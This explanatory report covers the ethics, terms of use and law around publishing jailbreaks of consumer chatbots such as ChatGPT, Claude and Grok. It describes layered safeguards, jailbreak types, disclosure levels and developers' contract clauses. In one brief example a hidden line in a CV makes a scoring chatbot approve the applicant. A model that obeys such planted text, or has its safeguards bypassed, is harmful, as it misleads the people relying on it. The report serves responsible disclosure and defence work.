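# Publishing jailbreaks of consumer AI systems: terms of use, permitted disclosure and ethics

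## What a jailbreak result is and what publishing it can reveal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Consumer AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are AI products that the public can use under standard terms. Someone who finds a jailbreak in one, whether an academic, a paid tester or a casual user, has to decide whom to tell, what to publish and when. Publication can warn users, let other researchers check the finding and put pressure on the developer, the company that makes and runs the system. It can also give the jailbreak to people who want the prohibited output. Software security researchers have faced a similar dilemma for decades, and many proposals for AI borrow their practices.

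What a researcher may disclose depends on contracts and law, and it can differ from what they ethically ought to disclose.

### How developers safeguard a chatbot

Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The innermost layer is training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering historical or preventive questions on the same subject. This kind of refusal is a tendency the model learns from examples rather than a programmed rule, so engineers can't fix a failure by correcting a faulty line of code.

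Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, explains that the company's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. A prompt that slips just past the boundary then tends to fall within this "safety margin" rather than among the dangerous requests. The drawback is that the classifiers also refuse some reasonable questions. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

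Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. At OpenAI, automated tools flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a ban can extend to the same user's other accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes warnings and account terminations, and a technique for condensing many conversations into summaries to help staff spot misuse that shows only in aggregate. A jailbreak gets past the training, the classifiers or both, but it does not by itself get past the monitoring, so a researcher can succeed with a prompt and lose the account later.

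### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

"I jailbroke Claude" can mean very different things. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin.

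Universal jailbreaks worry people most, and the difficulty of finding them varies widely. CNAS cites an Anthropic defense in which testers had found no universal jailbreak by January 2026, after more than 1,700 hours of attacks. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

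CNAS does not expect jailbreaks to be eliminated, because a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that boundary for every request. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against them.

### What is not a jailbreak

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user manipulates the model to get something the developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, as most commonly described, an outsider plants text that an AI system later reads while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a chatbot to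 score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. The victim is the recruiter, who did nothing unusual.

In a system prompt leak, a user coaxes the model into reciting its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's conversation. Anthropic does not regard such leaks as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its system prompts anyway. Ordinary security flaws are in the software around the model, such as an error that lets a stranger into a customer's account.

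Who will accept a report depends on how the finding is labelled. Google (2023) published rules for its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. The rules covered hidden prompt injections that altered a victim's account and leaks of system prompts that contained sensitive information, but they excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared reporting tool, uses the broader term "flaw" for all of these. It defines a flaw as any set of conditions that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet, and an incident as an event in which the harm, loss or breach has already happened.

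### Six levels of detail

Someone who publishes a jailbreak can reveal more or less of it. Suppose a book publisher offers readers of detective novels a chatbot called Gaslamp. Gaslamp will discuss plots, settings and characters, but its developer has trained it never to name the murderer. A researcher finds a way to make it do so.

| Level | What the publication reveals | What a reader of the Gaslamp report learns |
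|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a jailbreak exists | Somebody has got Gaslamp to name a murderer |
| 2 | Its success rate | It worked in 31 of 50 tries |
| 3 | Its general class | It relies on disguising the question |
| 4 | The method | Which disguise, and how to build one for any novel |
| 5 | The exact prompt | The full message, ready to paste |
| 6 | The harmful output | The gardener did it, and why |

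The biggest step is from level 3 to level 4, where a reader goes from knowing about the jailbreak to being able to rebuild it. At level 5, the reader no longer needs skill. CNAS makes a similar distinction when it rates how far a jailbreak has spread, ranking an openly published prompt above an openly published technique. Level 6 is different because the output does damage without the jailbreak. Even if Gaslamp's developer repairs the chatbot the same afternoon, the ending stays spoiled. This lasting damage is minor for a detective novel but serious for weapon instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and let researchers describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed.

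Level 1 gives away very little on its own, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. All complex software has flaws, so knowing that one exists in a given product doesn't materially help an attacker. In 2025 the team began a trial of announcing that it had privately reported a flaw, within a week of each report. Willis (2025) explained that the trial was meant to address delays by companies that build on other people's code, which are often slow to pass on fixes.

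The same reasoning applies to most jailbreaks, because everybody expects them to exist. It is weaker for a universal jailbreak of a model that has so far resisted them, because attackers learn from the announcement that one can be found. Even sparse information can have large effects on a business. In June 2026, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The government imposed export controls within days, and Anthropic shut off the model for everyone. At that point, Anthropic described the evidence as only verbal and the jailbreak as narrow.

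### How software security handles disclosure

Security researchers argued for years over what to do with a newly found flaw. Google (2010) described two camps. One wanted to tell the vendor (the company responsible for the software) privately and wait for a repair, to avoid putting users at undue risk. It called this "responsible disclosure", a name that presumes the approach is the right one. The other camp wanted immediate full disclosure, arguing that attackers might already be using the flaw and that publicity makes vendors fix it faster. Google saw no consensus on which approach was safer for users.

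Coordinated disclosure is the compromise that grew out of this. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor.
2. Both sides keep quiet for a limited period, the embargo.
3. The vendor develops a fix and releases it.
4. The vendor, the researcher or a coordinator publishes an advisory, a public notice that explains the flaw and the remedy.

The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, which has received reports since 1988 and is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It is useful when a vendor does not answer or when a flaw affects many vendors' products. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They decline some valid reports because the severity is low or they lack time. If they accept, they contact the vendor and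 start planning a public Vulnerability Note.

By default, CERT/CC publishes the note after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists, under a rule that took effect in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a shorter wait if attackers are already using the flaw and a longer one if the fix requires changing a technical standard. During the embargo, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including other vendors. It also defends publishing flaws that have no fix yet because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must go public to make the vendor act.

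### Where the 90 days came from

The most commonly quoted disclosure deadline is 90 days, set by Google's Project Zero. For more than a decade before, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Project Zero instead made the details public after 90 days, whether or not the vendor had finished the fix.

When Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, it called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" choice. The number was not based on a calculation. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, 120. Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch nearly ready.

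Vendors have mostly met Project Zero's deadline. By July 2025, 95 of the 2,131 flaws it had reported had gone public without a patch, so vendors had fixed about 95.5% in time. This doesn't show that the deadline made vendors faster. Project Zero's comparison of flaws in the same product over seven years is more relevant, because it found that one vendor's response became 40% faster, but the team was assessing its own policy.

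Project Zero, which made the 90-day rule famous, is phasing it out. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on November 13, 2026 that the limit would drop to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Language models have made it more likely that an attacker finds the same flaw during the embargo, and attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic announced its own cut three days later, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, vendors will get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. Those limits apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in software, and generally not to what outsiders report to Anthropic, including jailbreaks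 of Claude.

All these figures rest on a judgment about how fast vendors can repair software and how soon attackers will find the same flaw. A researcher who gives a chatbot's developer 90 days is using a deadline that wasn't designed for jailbreaks.

### Why jailbreaks fit the software model badly

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 82% of vendors had no policy specific to AI. According to the paper, this suggests that most vendors think their existing policies are enough. There are several reasons to doubt that they are.

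A typical software flaw works every time under the same conditions, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on each try. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff who handle reports there cannot always tell a mistaken report from something that happens once in a hundred attempts. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.99 to the power of 20), and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker needs only one success and can automate the attempts, although monitoring can pick up a pattern such as 300 forbidden requests from one account.

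Fixes for jailbreaks are also probabilistic. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" has no clear end unless the parties have agreed on what block rate counts as fixed. Software has a milder version of this problem. Silvanovich describes repeated exchanges with vendors over whether a flaw was really gone, and Project Zero no longer makes publication depend on the answer. A fixed publication date may be the part of the software model that suits jailbreaks best.

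The same method may also work on several developers' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore recommends coordination centers that would pass each report to everyone affected. At present, as Longpre and colleagues point out, the finder has to notify each developer separately. Some software flaws also affect several companies, and CERT/CC exists partly to deal with them. But Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. Telling more developers about a jailbreak that transfers between models makes a leak more likely, but any developer who isn't told will still be exposed on publication day.

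A developer can block the wording of a reported jailbreak while other jailbreaks of the same class still work. David C warns against filtering specific wordings to stop prompt injection, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and the warning also applies to jailbreaks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that engineers can often fix software flaws with a small code change, whereas many well-known AI weaknesses have no known remedy, though it grants that a few software flaws are incurable too.

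People disagree about how bad this is. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Anthropic had its new classifier ready less than three weeks after the government's order. But the 99% figure is for the specific technique in the report, and the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

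Jailbreaks are in one respect easier to deal with than software flaws, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the classifier for every user at once, while a software vendor must wait for customers to install the patch.

That advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download from the developer. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Those copies run without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring unless the people running them add their own. An embargo is meant to allow time for a repair, so it makes little sense when many copies will never receive one. But a jailbreak also adds less to what a skilled user can do with a copy, because that person can already train the refusals away. The greater worry may be that a prompt published as a finding about an open-weight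 model also works on ChatGPT or Claude.

### Permitted and responsible disclosure

Disclosure is permitted if the researcher's agreements and the law allow it. It is responsible, in the ethical sense rather than the older software sense, if the researcher can justify it morally. A disclosure can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

Suppose a researcher joins a bug bounty and signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information. The researcher submits a universal jailbreak, then realizes that it also works on a competitor's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in Anthropic's bounty for the most dangerous weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose even resolved ones outside the program without express consent. Suppose the researcher asks for consent and the developer refuses. A private warning would give attackers no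 information and would let the competitor protect its users. Breaking a promise counts for something, but the case for the warning is strong enough that giving it would be responsible, even though it isn't permitted.

Suppose another researcher reports a jailbreak through Anthropic's separate program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no NDA and allows publication once the two sides have coordinated the timing. On the agreed day, the researcher posts the exact prompt. The researcher has good reason to think the prompt also works on a second company's chatbot but has not told that company. The researcher has no account there, and so no contract with the company. If no law forbids the post, the disclosure is permitted, but it gives every reader a working prompt against a system whose developer has had no chance to respond. The researcher could have avoided this by emailing the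 second company and waiting a few weeks before posting.

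## What the terms of use forbid and allow

A person who starts using ChatGPT or Claude accepts the terms of use, a contract that usually also requires them to follow a separate usage policy and sometimes other policies. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), providers of public computers, websites and online platforms have long used such policies to restrict what customers may do.

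An ordinary user who deliberately jailbreaks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok without permission breaks the developer's terms of use. Developers have written much less about publishing jailbreaks than about testing for them. Publishing the result may also break the terms, depending on the developer, what is published and often how one reads a vague clause.

### The bans on testing

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same text in place on October 21. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.

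OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 20, go further and prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" as well as "circumventing our safeguards". The ban on unsolicited testing covers failed attempts, because someone whose fifty prompts are all refused has still tested ChatGPT without an invitation.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dated November 12, 2026, prohibits intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Somebody who asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer has probably not broken this rule, because they did not intend to bypass the guardrails. But a researcher who repeats the question to measure how often it works is acting intentionally.

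The November version also bans sustained and needless cruelty toward Anthropic's models. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), the company stressed that model testing remains permitted. That assurance is about the cruelty rule, so researchers shouldn't take it as permission to jailbreak.

Anthropic exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but this exemption belongs to the part of the policy about attacks on computers and networks. It covers a person who uses Claude to look for flaws in their own server. It doesn't cover attacks on Claude's own refusals, because the jailbreaking ban is in another part of the policy, where the only exception is prior authorization. Another clause bars users from circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". On its face, this prohibits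 researchers from using Claude to write jailbreaks for ChatGPT.

Google's general terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's safety and bug testing programs. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the chatbot Grok, uses the same three terms in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14. "Adversarial prompting" is broader than jailbreaking and could cover any prompt designed to make a model fail, such as a trick question meant to cause an arithmetic mistake.

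The Chinese developer DeepSeek has shorter and less specific rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares its terms with those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies had clauses against abusing the platform, and these often covered breaches of guardrails. DeepSeek's terms also require disputes to be heard in Hangzhou, which would be a serious obstacle for most foreign researchers. Davidson and colleagues consider independent research on how easily users can breach guardrails critically important, but conclude that companies' terms would prohibit it. They relied on the wording of the contracts and did not interview researchers, and the wording doesn't show how often companies enforce it.

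### Four questions for each developer

The table describes the position of an ordinary user without special permission.

| Developer | May you test for jailbreaks? | May you help others test? | May you post the output? | May you publish the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (terms of January 2026, usage policies of November 2026, undated publication policy) | No | No express ban, except on helping with reverse engineering | Yes, with a clear AI label, unless the content violates OpenAI's policies or may offend | Probably. OpenAI welcomes research publications and wants safety issues reported immediately |
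| Anthropic (consumer terms of October 2025, usage policy of November 2026) | No | Doubtful, because of a catch-all clause on harm to Anthropic | No general rule, but users may not distribute certain material, such as malware | No express rule, but a clause on reputational harm might apply |
| Google (general terms as ConductAtlas quotes them) | No, except in Google's own programs | The jailbreaking clause has no rule on this | The same passage forbids passing AI content off as human work | The jailbreaking clause has no rule on this |
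| SpaceXSI (use policy of August 2026, consumer terms of October 2026) | No | No | Only with permission and attribution, if one reads the terms literally | No express rule, but a ban on promoting violations might apply |

The first column is nearly uniform. The last is where a researcher who wants to publish has to interpret.

### What the contracts have on publication

OpenAI's 2026 terms still require ChatGPT users to comply with its *Sharing & publication policy*, though the policy is old. It has no date, but its sample wording for book authors refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020. It also requires users to follow a "Content Policy", which OpenAI merged into its usage policies in February 2023.

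Under the policy, people may generally post their own prompts and outputs on social media. They must first review each output, put their own or their company's name on it, and make it obvious that an AI produced it. They may not share content that violates OpenAI's rules or "may offend others". This restriction mostly affects level 6 in section 1, the harmful output itself, because a serious jailbreak often produces material that the rules exclude. But safeguards also block some harmless requests, and posting the answer to one of those breaks no content rule.

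The exact prompt (level 5) is harder to classify because many prompts contain nothing harmful in themselves. A strict reader of the policy could conclude that posting one is fine, even though anyone who pastes it into ChatGPT gets forbidden material. The policy was written for people sharing poems and screenshots, and it doesn't address text that is harmful only when someone enters it into a model.

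OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API (application programming interface), the service through which a customer's own software sends prompts to a model. It asks researchers who notice safety or security problems to submit them "immediately" through its disclosure program. The publication policy sets no embargo, so a researcher could report a problem and publish the same day without breaching it. OpenAI reserves the option of taking "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse, which could mean fixing the flaw or closing the researcher's account.

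Neither Anthropic's usage policy nor the list of prohibited uses in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, contains a rule about publishing research. But the list does forbid using the service, or helping another person use it, for conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms".

A widely read jailbreak report will embarrass the company whose chatbot it describes. Whether the clause forbids such a report depends on how broadly one reads it. On a narrow reading, it governs how people use Claude, and writing an article afterwards is not a use of Claude. On a broad reading, someone who tests Claude in order to publish is using it for conduct that harms Anthropic's reputation. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the restriction begins with accessing or using the services. But Anthropic could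 still rely on the broad reading to close an account, and few users would bother to contest it.

The same clause determines whether a Claude user may help others. Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid bypassing its "protective measures", but in a separate sentence that doesn't mention helping. Giving a colleague a jailbreak prompt therefore falls under the ban on help only if it fits something on the list, most likely the catch-all about detriment. Anthropic would have a stronger argument against a researcher who posts the prompt publicly than against one who describes its general class (level 3), since readers would need to do considerable further work to use the general class.

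SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, are stricter. Users may not use the service to violate the use policy, to help another person do so or to "promote" such behavior. A post that provides a ready-made prompt and invites readers to try it comes close to promotion, much closer than a paper that explains a weakness to people who build defenses. SpaceXSI would initially decide what counts as promotion.

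Under SpaceXSI's terms, users keep ownership of what Grok writes for them, but the same part of those terms requires them to get the company's permission, and to credit Grok, when they use it. Taken literally, this means a critic would need SpaceXSI's consent to quote one of Grok's answers. Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs only to users who comply with its terms, so a jailbreaker may never receive them. This probably matters little in practice, because Anthropic transfers only whatever rights it has, "if any".

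In many cases, testing a jailbreak breaches the terms of use but publishing it doesn't. However, a researcher who publishes under their own name gives the developer evidence of the test. A contract binds only the people who accept it, so a newspaper that has no agreement with the developer doesn't breach the terms by describing a jailbreak it received from a source. If its reporters open an account to check that the jailbreak works, the terms bind them as they do the source.

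### Telling a rival developer

The terms can also affect researchers who privately warn another company about a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on both ChatGPT and a competitor's chatbot, and the researcher sends the competitor the prompt along with fifty of ChatGPT's answers. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has barred users from supplying its models' outputs to train models meant as alternatives to its own. The ban also covers outputs from an evaluation if someone later supplies them for such training. If the competitor uses the fifty answers as examples of what to avoid when training its model to refuse, the researcher may have broken this rule.

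OpenAI presumably meant to prevent copying of its models, not safety warnings, and punishing a researcher for one would look bad. The researcher can avoid the question by sending the competitor only the prompt and a description of the result, so that the competitor can produce its own examples.

### Documents that conflict

OpenAI's documents conflict most visibly. Its publication policy is meant to help outsiders "understand and improve potential weaknesses", while its usage policies prohibit unsolicited safety testing. The two are hard to reconcile even if the publication policy is read as welcoming only publications about tests OpenAI has invited or problems people notice while doing something else. The policy does refer to issues that researchers "notice" in the course of their work, but it also lists worst-case behavior under adversarial inputs among the topics OpenAI would like outsiders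 to study, and studying that requires deliberate testing.

The newer usage policies also contain a smaller conflict. OpenAI lets customers use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits of its rules on training other models. But many standard benchmarks measure safety, for example by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests. Running one on ChatGPT without a request from OpenAI is both an evaluation and unsolicited safety testing.

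A user who relies on the more permissive document takes a risk, because the terms require compliance with all the documents. A ban on testing in one still applies even if another encourages publication. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, which set rules for particular products, prevail over the user's main agreement where the two conflict, but they don't rank the usage policies against the publication policy.

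Anthropic's usage policy allows jailbreaking with authorization, but its consumer terms ban bypassing protective measures and make no such exception. Anthropic could hardly enforce that ban in good conscience against a tester it had authorized. A careful researcher would still ask Anthropic to name both documents in its permission.

SpaceXSI's policy flatly prohibits jailbreaking, but a later line in the same policy allows members of an official "Red Team" (a group that attacks a system to test it), and anyone with the company's written consent, to circumvent safeguards. The later line must qualify the earlier one, or it would have no effect. Google also makes an exception for its own testing programs, but the bug bounty rules it published in 2023 excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session, so a researcher can't assume that joining a Google program authorizes a jailbreak.

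### What counts as authorization

SpaceXSI defines authorization most clearly, requiring a tester to have a place on the official Red Team or "official written consent". An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, accepted the company's "official blessing", which was more open to interpretation. Under SpaceXSI's current consumer terms, statements by employees don't form part of the agreement. If an engineer at the company replies "go for it" to a researcher on social media, SpaceXSI doesn't have to honor that as authorization.

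OpenAI can grant partners exceptions to its usage policies case by case, based on who they are, what they propose to do and what safeguards they will apply. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. If a university team gets permission to test ChatGPT for medical misinformation, the permission doesn't extend to weapons questions or to a colleague at another university. Tests that OpenAI has publicly invited may also be allowed, since they are not "unsolicited".

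Getting an exception may be difficult. Davidson and colleagues looked at OpenAI's similar approval requirement for national security uses and found no direct link to an application process. Without a clear way to apply, the right to request an exception is of little use to a graduate student who has no contacts at the company.

Anthropic's usage policy doesn't define "prior authorization", but "prior" means the authorization has to come before the test. An invitation to a testing program, such as Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 (see section 1), would presumably be enough if the program's scope covers the test.

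A researcher who writes to a developer for permission should get an answer that covers at least:

- the account and the people who will use it;
- the product and, if possible, the version of the model;
- the subjects of the forbidden requests;
- whether automated testing is allowed;
- what the researcher may do with the outputs, and whether publication needs a further agreement.

The last item will cause most of the trouble. The clauses quoted above require authorization for testing, but permission to test does not automatically include permission to publish. Authorization may even add restrictions on publication, such as an NDA.

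### What researcher access programs add

Access programs give selected people cheaper or broader use of a model. They are not the same as permission to break its safeguards.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers subsidized use of its API. Its list of especially important topics includes misuse, "red teaming" and robustness to adversarial inputs, so a jailbreak study would fit well, but the program description contains no exemption from the usage policies. An applicant who describes a jailbreak study in detail and is accepted has a good argument that OpenAI solicited the testing, but would be wise to get that in writing. OpenAI warns that reviews take time and replies only to successful applicants, so a rejected researcher can't tell a refusal from a slow review.

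Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which eligible users can apply for adjusted safeguards. A verified security professional might get answers about malware that Claude would refuse to give others, and so wouldn't need a jailbreak for ordinary work. Verification does little to help someone test whether the standard safeguards hold, because the public doesn't use the adjusted version, and a dangerous answer given to a verified user doesn't show how an unverified user could get it.

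### Business and API accounts

Serious testing usually takes many automated attempts, which the terms for consumer accounts restrict. Anthropic forbids automated access to its consumer services unless the user has an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. OpenAI bars consumers from extracting outputs "automatically or programmatically". A researcher who uses a script to try a jailbreak 300 times on the ChatGPT website probably breaks two rules, one about jailbreaking and one about automation.

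An API account solves only the automation problem. Anthropic's usage policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including API customers, people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and people who use another company's product built on Claude. SpaceXSI's use policy also covers its business customers, and the enterprise version of its *Terms of Service* (2026) requires them to impose equally protective terms on their own users. Someone who jailbreaks a shopping assistant may therefore break a rule that Anthropic or SpaceXSI wrote, without knowing whose model the shop uses.

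Results from an API may not hold for the consumer app, because a developer can run different safeguards on each. A researcher who has permission to test the API and wants to warn the public about the app also needs to run a few tests on the app, and the permission should cover them.

Business customers get somewhat more procedural protection before a suspension. SpaceXSI normally has to give them at least two business days to fix a breach before it suspends them, though not in urgent or repeated cases. It can block particular prompts immediately and without notice. An undated and apparently older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* requires the company to make reasonable efforts to notify a customer and allow time to resolve the issue before a suspension.

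In exchange, business contracts contain duties that consumers don't have. OpenAI's older business text includes a confidentiality clause that covers any information a customer should reasonably understand to be confidential. The clause exempts what the customer develops independently, so it should not cover a jailbreak that the customer finds alone. It could well cover details that OpenAI's staff reveal while discussing the report, such as how a classifier works or when the fix will arrive, and the researcher may then not be free to publish them.

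A June 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses prohibited tools that "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services, which would have covered even a test of Grok's speed. The general restrictions in the October 2026 version no longer include that wording.

SpaceXSI's consumer terms don't apply to Grok inside the social network X, which has its own terms. Written consent to test Grok on its own website may therefore not be valid on X, even though a user would regard it as the same chatbot. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's terms had no explicit clause on jailbreaking until a version that took effect on January 15, 2026.

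### Sanctions

The most likely penalty is losing the account. Anthropic may act as soon as it suspects a violation, by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. According to ConductAtlas, the wording before November 2026 listed throttling, suspension and termination but no warning. Anthropic also states that being blocked is not in itself a sign that the user violated the policy, which should reassure people whose harmless questions trigger a classifier.

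OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user breached its terms or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone, including OpenAI. SpaceXSI can do the same at its sole discretion and without notice, although its terms for European users require a reasonable and valid basis. Google combines automated detection with human review and notifies the user once it confirms a violation, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on its AI products or on the whole Google account, which would be much more serious for someone who keeps years of email there. It would be sensible to use a separate account even for authorized testing, if the developer agrees.

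All four companies accept appeals. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through a new account or someone else's, and treats doing so as a separate violation. SpaceXSI also excludes anyone it has removed before. These rules hamper disclosure, because a researcher whom the developer suspends after a report can no longer check whether the fix works.

A developer could also bring a legal claim. OpenAI's consumer terms require most disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, if the parties can't settle informally within 60 days. New users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Even if they don't, OpenAI may go directly to court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something, in cases of "unauthorized use or abuse". Disputes between SpaceXSI and most of its users go to courts in two Texas counties.

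The financial risk depends on indemnity clauses, in which a user promises to cover the company's losses. OpenAI's consumer terms impose one only on businesses and organizations. Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's also apply to individuals, and Anthropic's covers legal fees and even an "alleged" breach. If a reader followed harmful instructions that a researcher had extracted from Claude and posted, and a victim sued Anthropic, the company could try to pass the cost on to the researcher. The three companies' consumer terms limit only the company's liability for damages, not the user's, though local law may prevent the companies from enforcing such clauses in full.

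Under both OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's terms, failing to enforce a term once doesn't waive the right to enforce it later. So although people post jailbreaks on social media all the time, the contracts don't support reading this as a sign that developers don't mind.

### Can developers tell a researcher from an attacker?

The main argument for such broad bans is that a prompt doesn't prove its writer's motive, since a researcher and an attacker may ask for the steps to make a nerve agent in the same words. An exemption for anybody who claims to be a researcher would be useless, because attackers would claim it too. And if the model answers, the instructions are outside the company's control whatever the motive was.

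This is a convincing reason for the model to refuse, but a weaker reason to ban the testing, because developers can consider more than one prompt. They can look at the rest of the conversation and the account's history, and OpenAI's staff already read flagged conversations in context. Anthropic's verification programs depend on the company being able to check who someone is before giving them more access. Such checks cost money and some attackers will fool them, but they still give developers evidence beyond the prompt.

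What people do after a jailbreak works also helps distinguish researchers from attackers. Researchers often send the jailbreak to the developer within days, which attackers have little reason to do. But someone could extract everything they want and then file a report as cover. A developer could deal with this by protecting only those who stop once they have shown that the jailbreak works, and by checking its logs to see whether they did. Proposals for safe harbors, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow set rules, include conditions of this kind.

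OpenAI also needs its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" less than it might seem, because its terms already allow it to suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm". Without the ban, it could still close the account of a person who kept asking for nerve agents, and it wouldn't have to prove what that person intended. The ban also forbids tests that endanger nobody, such as checking whether ChatGPT gives sensible advice to an invented patient with chest pain, though such a prompt doesn't look like an attack.

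The argument that attackers are hard to identify is weakest when it comes to publication. When a researcher asks a developer about a draft paper, the developer already knows the person's name, their findings and what they plan to reveal, so it doesn't have to guess their motives from a prompt. The argument can't justify leaving researchers unsure whether a critical article counts as "reputational harm", and a developer could remove that doubt with one sentence in its terms.

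Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that companies would attach to their terms. It would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight, as academic licenses already do for commercial software and datasets. This would suit universities, which have ethics committees, but would be less useful to the hobbyists and freelancers who also find jailbreaks, unless someone offered them a comparable review.

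## Legal risk and safe harbors for researchers

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account has usually broken a contract but not a law. The developer can close the account or sue, but a claim for breach of contract normally recovers only losses the company can prove, and a few hundred forbidden prompts cost it very little. The risk is greater when the jailbreak also violates a statute, because the researcher may then face prosecution or a lawsuit that doesn't depend on the terms of use.

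In the US, researchers worry most about two statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Companies can also sue under it, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. For decades, courts disagreed about whether violating a website's terms made access unauthorized. If it did, someone who lied about their height on a dating site whose terms ban false information could be committing a federal crime.

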